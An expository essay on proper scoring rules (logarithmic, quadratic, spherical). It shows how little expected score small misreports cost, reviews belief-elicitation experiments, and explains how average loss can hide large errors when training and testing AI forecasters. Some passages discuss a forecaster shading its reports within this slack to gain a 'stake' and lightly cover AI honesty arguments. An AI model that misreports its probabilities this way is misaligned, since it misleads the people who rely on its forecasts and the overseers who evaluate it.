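# How much room proper scoring rules leave for small misreports

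## Scoring rules and the problem of the almost truthful report

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by assigning a number to the stated probability and the outcome that followed. Meteorologists developed such rules to assess weather forecasts, economists use them to elicit people's beliefs, and AI developers use them to train forecasting models. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, mention that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its users with the quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, and that Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule. Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster can get the highest expected score only by reporting exactly what he or she believes, but they do much less to discourage reports that are nearly truthful.

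Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.70 but reports 0.72. The quadratic score is minus the squared distance between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The truthful report has an expected score of −(0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70²) = −0.2100. The report of 0.72 has an expected score of −(0.7 × 0.28² + 0.3 × 0.72²) = −0.2104. The misreport lowers the expected score by 0.0004, which would be a loss of 40 cents if a client paid the forecaster $1,000 per point. If the forecaster's belief is right, the event happens seven times in ten, and each time the misreport scores 0.0116 better than the truthful report. It scores 0.0284 worse the other three times, so it does worse only on average over many forecasts.

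### Proper and strictly proper rules

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q receives a score S(q, y) when the outcome is y, with higher scores better. The forecaster's expected score is p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0). The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The distinction matters because a rule that scores every report zero is proper but gives forecasters no reason to report their beliefs truthfully. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses "proper" for what most authors call strictly proper, and much of the recent statistical literature reverses the sign so that lower scores are better.

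Scoring rules that look plausible can reward misreporting. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) compares two penalties for a forecaster who believes 0.60 and considers announcing 0.65. With the squared error, the expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.2425, which discourages the exaggeration. With the absolute error, it falls from 0.48 to 0.47. The absolute-error penalty keeps falling until the report reaches 1, where it is 0.40, so a forecaster who followed the incentive would claim certainty about an event they think is 60% likely.

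The argument for truthfulness also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. A risk-averse forecaster might prefer a report that makes the score less variable, and one who wants to influence how others act on the forecast might accept a lower score to do so.

### The logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules

Most of the literature uses three strictly proper rules. The table below shows their form for a yes-or-no event, with a truthful forecaster's expected score in the last column.

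| Rule | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score when truthful, G(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln q | ln(1 − q) | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) |
| Quadratic (Brier) | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −p(1 − p) |
| Spherical | q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | √(p² + (1 − p)²) |

A report of 0.72 on an event that happens scores −0.329 under the logarithmic rule, −0.078 under the quadratic rule and 0.932 under the spherical rule. If the event does not happen, the scores are −1.273, −0.518 and 0.362.

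Under each rule, the truthful report maximizes the expected score. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score changes with the report q at a rate of 2(p − q), so it rises until q reaches the belief p and falls after that. Under the logarithmic rule, the rate is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is also zero only at q = p. The spherical rule can be explained geometrically. If the report is drawn as an arrow with coordinates q and 1 − q and rescaled to length 1, the score is the rescaled coordinate for the actual outcome. The expected score is then the projection of the belief, an arrow with coordinates p and 1 − p, onto the direction of the report. This projection is longest when the two arrows point the same way.

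Unlike the other two rules, the logarithmic rule has no lower bound. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that happens scores minus infinity, while the worst possible quadratic score is −1. The logarithmic rule is also local, meaning that with three or more possible outcomes, the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, describe it as essentially the only proper rule with this property.

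Multiplying a strictly proper rule by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves it strictly proper, so a raw loss such as 0.0004 means little without the scale. The Brier score has two versions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, sum the squared error over every possible outcome, which for a yes-or-no event counts the same error twice. In that version, the misreport of 0.72 adds 0.0008 to the expected loss.

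### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

The expected-score function G, in the last column of the table, fully determines a rule. In each case G is convex, meaning its graph curves upward like a bowl, so a forecaster who is nearly sure of the outcome expects a better score than one who gives it a 50% chance.

For a fixed report q, the expected score p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0) is a straight line in the belief p, running from S(q, 0) at p = 0 to S(q, 1) at p = 1. Each possible report has its own line. If the rule is proper, a forecaster with belief p does best by reporting q = p, so G(p) is the height of the highest line at p. G is therefore convex, because the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex. The line for report q meets G at p = q and never rises above it, so it is the tangent to G there, provided that G has no corner at that point.

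The construction also works in reverse. Draw any strictly convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1, draw its tangent at the report q, and read off the height of the tangent at the two edges. Those heights are the two scores of a strictly proper rule:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

Here G′ is the slope of the curve. This correspondence between proper rules and convex functions is called the McCarthy–Savage representation. John McCarthy stated a version of it in 1956, without proof according to Border's *Convexity and incentive design*. Leonard Savage developed it in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous statement that also covers curves with corners and scores of minus infinity.

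In the opening example, the quadratic rule has G(p) = −p(1 − p), so at the report of 0.72 the curve has height −0.2016 and slope 0.44. The tangent at that point reaches −0.0784 at the right edge, which is the score if the event happens, and −0.5184 at the left edge, which is the score if it does not. At the forecaster's belief of 0.70, the tangent has height −0.2104 and the curve has height −0.2100. The gap of 0.0004 is the expected score the forecaster loses by misreporting, which mathematicians call the Bregman divergence of G.

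Neyman points out that this gap is both what an expert expects to lose by reporting 0.72 while believing 0.70 and what an expert loses on average by sincerely believing 0.72 when the correct probability is 0.70. It is therefore impossible to tell a small lie from a small mistake using scores alone.

### From paying experts to training models

The same formulas can also be used to fit a statistical model. The developer collects past cases with known outcomes, has the model produce a probability for each, and adjusts the model to maximize its average score. With the logarithmic rule, this is maximum likelihood, the standard method of classical statistics. It is also the usual way to train language models, where it is called minimizing cross-entropy loss. A theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel's review justifies the approach by showing that, when a rule is strictly proper, only the true probabilities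 given the model's inputs achieve the best expected score.

Developers choose among the rules for practical reasons. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes a small model for quick decisions, combines cross-entropy with the Brier score, partly because the Brier penalty for a rare confident error is bounded. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies proper rules to a language model's confidence in its own answers. Rewarding only correct answers does not penalize overconfidence, which the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) gives as a reason to use proper scores.

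When forecasting news events, the model usually writes out some reasoning before stating a probability, and developers train it by reinforcement learning. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B produce eight answers to each question. They scored the final probability in each answer against the outcome and subtracted the average score of the eight. Training then made the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

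A common variant of this procedure also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which can undo the propriety of the rule. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaBet* that this division can shift the probability toward which training pushes the model. As a rough example, suppose the correct probability is 0.70 and the sampled reports cluster tightly around it. Under the quadratic rule, the scores spread in proportion to 0.6 if the event happens and 1.4 if it does not. Dividing by those spreads gives the two outcomes weights of 0.7/0.6 and 0.3/1.4, so the update pushes toward about 0.84 instead of 0.70. Both teams left the division out.

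### What counts as the truth

A scoring rule plays a different role for an expert than for a trained model. The expert has a belief, knows the rule, and chooses what to report. A strictly proper rule gives the expert an incentive to report truthfully, which means reporting what they believe, even if the belief is badly wrong.

A scoring rule can shape a model's reports even if the model has no information about the rule. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the score, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. After many such steps, the model produces reports that tend to score well. It may or may not have anything that could be called a belief separate from its report. For such a model, the truthful report, p, is the correct probability given its inputs.

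Ye and colleagues trained a model on the negative Brier score while letting it search a news archive, and they distinguish two kinds of loss. The information gap is the loss from failing to find evidence that the archive contained. The reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability that differs from the one supported by the evidence found. Suppose the articles the model read support 0.70, because the full archive would support 0.80 in half of such cases and 0.60 in the other half. The information gap is then 0.01 on average. If the model reports 0.72, the reporting gap adds 0.0004. The information gap is 25 times as large, although only the misreport departs from the truth in the sense used here.

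*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard to argue that honest predictors are safe. It too distinguishes the honest forecast at the exact minimum of the training loss from the approximation that a real model reaches.

### One best report, many nearly as good

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, exactly one report maximizes a forecaster's expected score, but a small misreport lowers that score only slightly. The expected score is flat at its peak, so the loss from a small error grows with the square of the error. Under the quadratic rule, a report that is off by 0.10 lowers the expected score by 0.01, while one that is off by 0.01 lowers it by 0.0001.

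Training does not reach the exact optimum. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions with five strictly proper rules, all of which have the same best report, so perfect training would have produced the same forecasts each time. On 965 new questions, the five models had average Brier losses between 0.1648 and 0.1731, and their average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies ranged from 0.043 to 0.095. Some of this variation is probably luck, because the main comparison used one training run per rule. The Brier-trained and log-trained models differed by 0.0005 in Brier loss, and repeated runs showed that small differences between those two depend on the random seed. Yet 0.0005 is slightly more than the increase in Brier loss if an otherwise perfect forecaster shifted every report by 0.02.

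How much this matters depends partly on the curvature and the tolerance. The curvature is the second derivative G″(p), which measures how sharply the expected-score function bends near the belief. Where it is high, the tangent falls away from the curve quickly, so even small misreports noticeably lower the expected score. The tolerance is the expected loss that training or a test fails to catch, or that the forecaster doesn't care about. Together they determine the slack, the range of reports whose expected loss stays within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0004 under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes 0.70 can report anything from 0.68 to 0.72.

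Slack alone gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one end of that range to the other, but a stake does. A stake is a benefit that the forecaster gets from what the report causes, apart from the score. If a report of 0.72 would bring a benefit worth 0.001 points, an expert who weighed that benefit against the score would accept an expected loss of 0.0004 points for a net gain of 0.0006.

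## Calculating the cost of a small misreport

The expected score lost by reporting q while believing p is the gap at p between the curve G and its tangent at q. Harremoës (2017), in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization*, calls this gap the regret and shows that it also measures avoidable losses in data compression, investment and the extraction of energy from a physical system. A few lines of algebra give a formula for the gap that explains why small misreports lower the expected score so little.

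### From the tangent to a formula

The tangent at q has height G(q) and slope G′(q), so its height at p is G(q) + G′(q)(p − q). Subtracting this from G(p) gives the misreport cost:

C(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q).

For the quadratic rule, G(p) = p² − p and G′(q) = 2q − 1. Putting these into the formula and cancelling terms leaves (p − q)², which is 0.02² = 0.0004 in the opening example.

To see how the cost builds up under any smooth rule, hold the belief fixed and differentiate with respect to the report. The derivative is −G′(q) − G″(q)(p − q) + G′(q). The first and last terms cancel, so the cost rises at the rate (q − p)G″(q). This rate is zero at the truthful report, which means that the cost has no first-order term, and it grows as the report moves away. If the curvature G″ hardly changes between p and q, adding up the rate over a misreport of size d gives

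C ≈ G″(p)d²/2.

The same result can be explained in terms of betting. Subtracting the two score formulas in the McCarthy–Savage representation gives S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) = G′(q), so the slope at the report is how much more the forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, this difference is 0.40 for a report of 0.70 and 0.44 for a report of 0.72. A forecaster who moves from 0.70 to 0.72 in effect buys 0.04 of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens, at prices that rise from 0.70 to 0.72. The contract is worth 0.70 to this forecaster, who therefore overpays by 0.01 per contract on average and expects to lose 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004. A misreport half as large would buy half as much of the contract at half the average overpayment, so the expected loss would be a quarter as large.

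### The curvature of the three rules

Differentiating each expected-score function twice gives its curvature. The logarithmic rule has slope ln(p/(1 − p)) and curvature 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which equals 1/(p(1 − p)). The quadratic rule has slope 2p − 1 and curvature 2 everywhere. The spherical rule has slope (2p − 1)/√(p² + (1 − p)²) and curvature 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2).

The table shows the exact cost of overstating a probability by one percentage point.

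| Rule | Curvature G″(p) | Belief 0.50, report 0.51 | Belief 0.10, report 0.11 | Belief 0.01, report 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 0.00020 | 0.00052 | 0.00312 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| Spherical | 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2) | 0.00014 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 |

Under the quadratic rule, doubling a 1% risk to 2% costs no more than calling an even chance 51%. The logarithmic rule makes the first misreport almost 16 times as expensive as the second. The spherical rule goes the other way, because its curvature falls from 2.83 at an even chance to 1 at certainty. (The three rules have different ranges, so comparing them with each other fairly requires a common scale, which a later section supplies.)

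Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, treat the choice of rule as a value judgment about which probabilities are far apart. Someone who picks the logarithmic rule judges 0.01 and 0.001 to be quite different, while someone who picks the quadratic rule judges them to be very similar. A forecaster who believes 0.01 but reports 0.001 loses 0.014 in expected score under the logarithmic rule and 0.00008 under the quadratic rule.

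### Where the approximation fails

The approximation G″(p)d²/2 is exact for the quadratic rule, whose curvature is constant, and works well for the spherical rule, whose curvature changes slowly. Under the logarithmic rule, it can be badly wrong for rare events. At a belief of 0.01 the curvature is 101, so for a report of 0.02 the formula gives a loss in expected score of 101 × 0.01²/2 = 0.0051. The true loss is 0.0031. The formula overestimates the loss because it holds the curvature at 101, while the actual curvature falls to 51 as the report moves from 0.01 to 0.02.

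Understating a small probability lowers the expected score by more than the formula predicts, because the curvature rises as the report approaches zero. If the forecaster with a belief of 0.01 reports 0.005, the formula predicts a loss of 0.0013, but the true loss is 0.0019. If the forecaster reports exactly zero, the expected loss is infinite. Under the logarithmic rule, understating a small risk therefore lowers the expected score more than overstating it by the same amount.

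The accuracy of the approximation depends on the size of the misreport relative to the probability. The next term in the expansion is G‴(p)d³/3, which for a rare event under the logarithmic rule changes the estimate by a fraction of roughly 2d/(3p). Overstating a probability by a tenth of its value therefore makes the approximation about 6% too high, which seldom matters. If the report q is double the belief p, it is safer to use the exact expected loss in score, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

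### From a tolerance to a range of reports

The formula also works backwards. If a loss of e is tolerable, then any misreport with G″(p)d²/2 ≤ e is tolerable too, so the slack extends on each side of the belief by about

d = √(2e/G″(p)).

With a tolerance of e = 0.001, the quadratic rule allows a misreport of √e ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points, at every belief p. The logarithmic rule allows approximately √(2e × p(1 − p)), which is 2.2 percentage points at an even chance and about 0.4 at a belief of 0.01. For the 0.01 belief, calculating the expected loss exactly gives a range of allowed reports from 0.62% to 1.51%, with both ends slightly higher than the formula gives.

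For rare events, a range of a few percentage points can include very different claims. Under the quadratic rule with the same tolerance, a forecaster who believes that an accident has a 1% chance can report anything from 0%, which means the accident is impossible, to 4.2%, which is about four times the probability the forecaster believes.

Narrowing the slack is expensive because of the square root. Suppose a client pays $1,000 per unit of score and the forecaster doesn't care about an expected loss of $1. The tolerance is then 0.001, and the slack is 3.2 percentage points on each side. To cut the slack to 0.32 percentage points, the client would have to pay $100,000 per unit, since a slack one-tenth as wide requires a tolerance one-hundredth as large. These figures apply to a single question, and a tolerance for the average loss over many questions leaves much more room on some of them,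 as the next section explains.

### Could a rule make small misreports expensive?

The calculation above assumed that G is smooth, but a convex curve can also have kinks, where its slope jumps. With kinks, a rule might seem able to avoid the problem by making the loss proportional to the misreport, so that halving the misreport would only halve the loss.

In the simplest case, a forecaster says only whether the event is more or less likely than 50%, and gets one point if the outcome matches and nothing otherwise. Here G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, a V-shaped curve with a kink at 0.5, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. A forecaster who believes 0.52 but says "less likely" expects 0.48 instead of 0.52, a loss of 0.04. With a belief of 0.51, the loss is 0.02. The loss equals the jump in slope times the distance between the belief and the kink, so it is first-order. Under the quadratic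 rule, a forecaster who believes 0.52 and reports 0.49 loses only 0.0009.

The drawback of the V-shaped rule is that it gives no incentive anywhere else. A forecaster who believes 0.70 expects the same score from reporting 0.51, 0.70 or 0.99, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) looked for the bounded rule that best rewards a forecaster for doing some research before answering. When the forecaster reports a single expected value, such as a probability or a student's likely grade, the best rule is V-shaped with its kink at the value that everyone expected beforehand. They point out that blending in a small amount of a strictly proper rule makes the V-shaped rule strictly proper. However, a small amount adds only a little curvature.

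A rule can have more than one kink. Suppose the forecaster must answer in multiples of ten percentage points and receives the quadratic score. The graph of the best expected score is then made of straight pieces that meet at kinks at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, where the best answer changes. At each kink the slope jumps by 0.2. Someone who believes 0.66 and answers 60% instead of 70% loses 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. According to the economist Paul Healy's lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods*, scaled versions of the quadratic rule are the only proper rules that always make the nearest permitted answer the best one. A forecaster who believes exactly 0.70 loses 0.01 by answering 60%, which is more than the smallest possible misreport would lose on a finer scale. But a forecaster whose belief is near 0.65 loses almost nothing by choosing either 60% or 70%. Refining the scale to single percentage points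 adds more kinks but shrinks each jump in slope to 0.02.

No rule can have a kink at every probability. The slope of a convex curve never decreases, so the jumps at different kinks cover separate ranges of slope. Each range contains a fraction that lies in none of the others, and all fractions fit in a single list, so there are at most countably many kinks. They may be close together, but almost all probabilities have none. Healy's notes also imply a limit on the total size of the jumps. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the slope of G can only run from −1 to 1, so the kinks and the curvature elsewhere can together raise it by at most 2.

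A forecaster whose belief lies to one side of a kink loses a lot by reporting across it, but the kink does little to deter small misreports by a forecaster whose belief lies exactly on it. If a forecaster has any belief p strictly between 0 and 1 and reports a slightly higher value, p + d, then by convexity the misreport lowers the expected score by at most d times the increase in slope between a point just above p and the report. As d shrinks to zero, so does this increase, whether or not p is a kink. The same argument works for reports below p. Under every proper rule, therefore, a forecaster with a given belief can find misreports so small that the expected loss is negligible even relative to their size.

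### The flat-maximum critique

In the 1970s, the decision analysts Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards pointed out that the expected payoff in many decision experiments is nearly flat around its maximum. Subjects can make visibly wrong choices and lose only a few cents, so an experimenter cannot tell whether they misunderstood the problem or had little reason to be precise. Economists later called this the flat-maximum critique, and Glenn Harrison used it in 1989 to challenge the interpretation of auction experiments.

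Scoring rules are an especially clear example of a flat maximum, because the flatness follows from their being proper. The best-known recent experiment found that people's misreports tend to go in one direction. Flatness alone would produce misreports on both sides of the truth, because a small error in either direction lowers the expected score by about the same amount.

### What people report when the truth is known

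Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule, a version of the quadratic rule that many experimental economists prefer. The score is the chance of winning a fixed prize, not an amount of money. A subject who reports a probability q for an event wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning, including someone who dislikes risk, should report truthfully.

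The loss from a misreport is the same as before, now measured as a lower probability of winning the prize. Someone whose belief is 0.80 has an 84% chance of winning if they report it truthfully, 83% if they report 0.70, and 80% if they report 0.60. With an $8 prize, the ten-point misreport lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which costs 8 cents on average.

The experimenters needed subjects whose beliefs they knew. They showed undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, stated the chance that the computer would select the red one, such as 8 in 10, and asked for the probability that the selected urn was red. The correct first answer was the number on the screen. Each subject did this for ten rounds, and in each round made two more guesses after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. Everyone read that accurate answers would give them the largest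 chance of winning.

The treatments differed in what else the subjects learned. The first group had full information: for any answer they considered, the screen showed the chance of winning in each case. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group saw no numbers about the incentives. A fourth received a short verbal description of the payment procedure, without numbers. About 60 people took part in each treatment. The last three columns of the table cover the rounds in which the stated chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%.

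| Treatment | False answers, all rounds | False answers, uneven chances | Toward 50% | Toward the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Information and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Verbal description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

Showing people the incentives made them less truthful. Of the fully informed subjects, 15% gave the right answer in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who saw no numbers. The false answers missed by 17 percentage points on average, and an error of that size costs about 22 cents under the rule.

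In another treatment, 60 subjects were given no numbers at first but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. Their rate of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also removed the question about beliefs and let 162 people choose among the pairs of winning chances that the rule offers. Most did not choose the best pair. When the red chance applied with a probability of 20%, half of them chose a pair closer to the middle than the best one, and a fifth chose a pair closer to the nearer extreme.

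### Why the errors lean toward the middle

A subject who believes the urn is red with probability 0.80 but reports 0.70 lowers their chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes are a loss of 4 points and a gain of 3, so the misreport lowers the overall chance of winning by 1 percentage point. Someone who doesn't weight the changes correctly sees a small loss and a large gain. One subject explained staying close to 50–50 by noting that it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had selected.

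Changing the formula would not remove this temptation. Healy and Kagel note in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* that under any truthful mechanism, the gain in the unlikely case must exceed the loss in the likely case by a ratio of p to 1 − p for very small changes. At a belief of 0.80, the ratio is 4 to 1. Weighted by probability, the gain and the loss cancel at the truthful report, which is why that report is the best one and why the first-order term vanishes there. A subject who gives the unlikely outcome slightly too much weight will move the report toward the middle, and will lose little expected payoff because it is nearly flat around its maximum.

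Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38% of the fully informed group's false answers on uneven chances to the task itself, because they occurred at that rate even without numbers. Another 25% disappeared when subjects had the calculator, which suggests these people had trouble combining the two chances. The remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives, perhaps a wish to hedge. Subjects' attitudes to risk did not predict their errors. In an online test of the ordinary quadratic rule, false answers on uneven chances also rose when subjects saw the incentives, from 25.6% to 39.2%.

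Misreports that cost pennies can still change a study's conclusion. The same team repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, using the binarized rule to ask participants how likely they were to have won a tournament. Men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did when participants had no numerical information about the incentives. When participants had that information, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, mainly because the men's answers were closer to the middle.

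### The disagreement about these experiments

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the study's original data and confirmed the bias toward the centre. Their replication report shows that the statistics are sound, but not that other subjects would behave the same way. Niklas Lehmann tried to test this at a conference in 2025, but his trial registration lists only 8 participants out of a planned 140.

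Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) suggest that people may naturally tend to answer near the middle of any scale. That may be true in other settings, but it does not explain the Pittsburgh results well, because the subjects who saw no numbers used the same scale and did not favor the middle.

Healy and Kagel present the most detailed challenge. They had subjects at Ohio State University answer questions alone and in teams of two, and read the teams' chat messages to see what people believed and whether they tried to manipulate their answers. For a jar with 12 red balls out of 20, 96.6% of individuals under the binarized rule gave the correct 60%, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no incentives. Independent readers of the chats found that teams under the binarized rule departed from a stated belief in only 8 of about 670 answers. Most errors occurred on hard questions, and hiding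 the incentives did not generally prevent them. After one draw from an urn, 59.5% of teams under the binarized rule got the updated probability wrong, as did 73.1% of teams without incentive information.

These results suggest that deliberate misreporting is rare, but they are a weak test of the pull toward the middle. The two easy probability questions had correct answers of 50% and 60%, so subjects had little or no room to shift their answers toward the middle, while the Pittsburgh effect appeared at 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. On the coin-flip question, 84.8% of individuals who saw the incentives answered correctly, compared with 93.7% of those who didn't. Healy and Kagel also ran an online version with about 100 people in each of five treatments, and concluded that the results are sensitive to the interface. Their subjects typed a number, whereas the Pittsburgh subjects clicked on a slider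 with winning chances that kept changing below it.

They also compared the binarized rule with a price list of 100 rows, which helps show how much the size of the incentive matters. On each row, the subject chooses between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. One row, picked at random, determines the payment. Each row is a small V-shaped rule with its own kink, but because each counts only one time in a hundred, the kinks together form a nearly smooth curve. Its curvature is 1, half that of the binarized rule, so a ten-point misreport costs about 4 cents instead of 8. Subjects did about equally well under both.

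Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that rewards lying. It gives a winning chance of q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't, so a subject who believes the event has a 60% chance should report 100%. Reporting 60% instead lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 52%, which costs 64 cents, eight times the cost of a ten-point lie under the binarized rule. Even so, 89.8% of individuals and every team answered 60%. Healy and Kagel attribute this to an aversion to lying and a general insensitivity to incentives. If they are right, the binarized rule did little to produce the honest answers subjects gave under it.

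Danz and colleagues maintain their view in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), which concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes an online comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, which suggests that the theoretical advantages of such methods over simply asking people do not always produce better data. By contrast, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found support for an earlier result that the binarized rule performs better than the ordinary quadratic rule, although this does not show that it performs better than asking without payment.

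Danz and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't need an exact probability should ask a coarser question with a stronger incentive, such as whether the chance of an event exceeds 30%. As a single row of the price list, this would be a choice between $8 if the event happens and a 30% chance of $8. A subject who believes the chance is 40% and picks the wrong option gives up 10 percentage points of winning chance, worth 80 cents on average. But the researcher learns only whether the subject's belief is above or below 30%.

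## How a small average loss can hide large errors

A scoring rule grades one question at a time, but developers and testers judge a forecaster by its average over many. They have little choice, because each question resolves only once, and one outcome reveals almost nothing about the error in one probability. An average is more informative. Chakraborty, Das and Lavoie (2015), in *How to show a probabilistic model is better*, derive the reason in a few lines of algebra: a model's average loss equals its average misreport cost plus a constant that depends only on the questions. For the Brier score,

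average loss = average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − q)².

The first term is the loss of a perfect forecaster, and the second is the excess loss. When two models answer the same questions, the first term cancels, so the difference between their average losses estimates the difference between their average squared errors.

The average limits the total error but not how it is spread across questions. A forecaster with an average excess loss of 0.001 could be off by 3.2 percentage points on every question (0.032² ≈ 0.001). It could also report the correct probability on 99 questions in a hundred and be off by 32 points on the other (0.316² / 100 ≈ 0.001), for example by reporting 8% when the correct probability is 40%. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell the two cases apart. Even the 0.0005 gap between Turtel and colleagues' Brier-trained and log-trained models is as large as the average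 loss from a 22-point error on one question in a hundred.

### How many questions can have a large error

Let s be the share of questions on which the error exceeds some size t. Each of these questions has a squared error of more than t², so together they contribute more than s × t² to the average. The average is only e, so s × t² cannot exceed e, and

s ≤ e/t².

The table applies this limit to an excess Brier loss of 0.001.

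| Error larger than | Largest possible share of questions |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 40% |
| 10 points | 10% |
| 20 points | 2.5% |
| 50 points | 0.4% |
| 90 points | 0.12% |

A forecaster approaches these shares only if it answers all the other questions almost perfectly, so most will have fewer large errors than the table allows. But the average loss alone is not enough to rule these shares out.

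The same arithmetic applies to a category of questions, such as those about nuclear accidents. If the category makes up a share s of the test, the average squared error within it can be as high as e/s. With an excess loss of 0.001 and a share of 1%, the forecaster can be off by 32 points on every question in the category. With a share of 0.1%, it can be off by 100 points, the largest error possible, so the same excess loss doesn't limit its errors there at all.

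The problem gets worse if users ask about the category more often than the testers did. Suppose the excess loss in the test is 0.001, the category makes up 0.5% of the test questions, and all of the forecaster's errors fall in it. The average squared error in the category is then 0.2. If the category makes up 20% of the questions in use, the excess loss rises to 0.04.

Bengio and colleagues define their standard of caution by the share of questions on which a predictor fails. It fails on a question if, for example, it reports more than 95% when the evidence supports less than 90%. They assume that enough training makes large errors arbitrarily rare among the questions asked in use, but acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions. The table shows how much training this could take. Each failure in the example is an error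 of more than 5 points, so an excess Brier loss of 0.001 allows failures on up to 40% of questions. Guaranteeing failures on less than 1% of questions would require an excess loss below 0.000025.

### More than two outcomes

When a question has three or more possible outcomes, the belief and the report are lists of probabilities, and the curvature becomes a matrix. Its entry H_ij is the second derivative of G with respect to the probabilities of outcomes i and j. If the report differs from the belief by d_1, d_2 and so on, the misreport cost is approximately

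C ≈ ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij d_i d_j.

For the logarithmic rule, G is the sum of p_i ln p_i, so its matrix of second derivatives has 1/p_i on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exact expected loss from reporting q when the true probabilities are p is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i), in nats.

The matrix matters because the expected loss now depends on which outcomes gain and lose probability. Suppose a forecaster believes three election candidates have chances of 60%, 39% and 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, moving one percentage point from the first candidate to the second in the report lowers the expected score by 0.0002 nats. Moving it from the first to the third lowers the score by 0.0032 nats, about 15 times as much, because it doubles the third candidate's reported chance. Under the quadratic rule, summed over all three outcomes, either change lowers the expected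 score by 0.0002.

### What a small divergence means for a decision

Most people who use a forecast care about how far off its probabilities could be, and they cannot read that directly from a loss in nats. Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, where an event can be any group of outcomes. In the election example, both changes have a total variation distance of 0.01.

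Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

total variation ≤ √(divergence/2).

For two outcomes, the curvature of the logarithmic rule is 1/(p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the curvature is at least 4, and a misreport of size d raises the expected loss by at least 4d²/2 = 2d². With more outcomes, we can put those that the report understates in one group and the rest in another. The total variation distance d is then the difference between the true and reported probabilities of the first group. Merging outcomes never increases the divergence, which is the added expected loss, so the loss still rises by at least 2d².

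Suppose an investor's possible payoffs all lie within a range of $1 million, and the forecast diverges from the correct probabilities by 0.001 nats. The total variation distance is then at most about 0.022, so the investor misjudges the expected payoff of any option by at most about $22,000. An investor who picks the option that looks best could overrate it and underrate the best one by that amount each, and so could end up with an expected payoff up to about $45,000 below the best option's.

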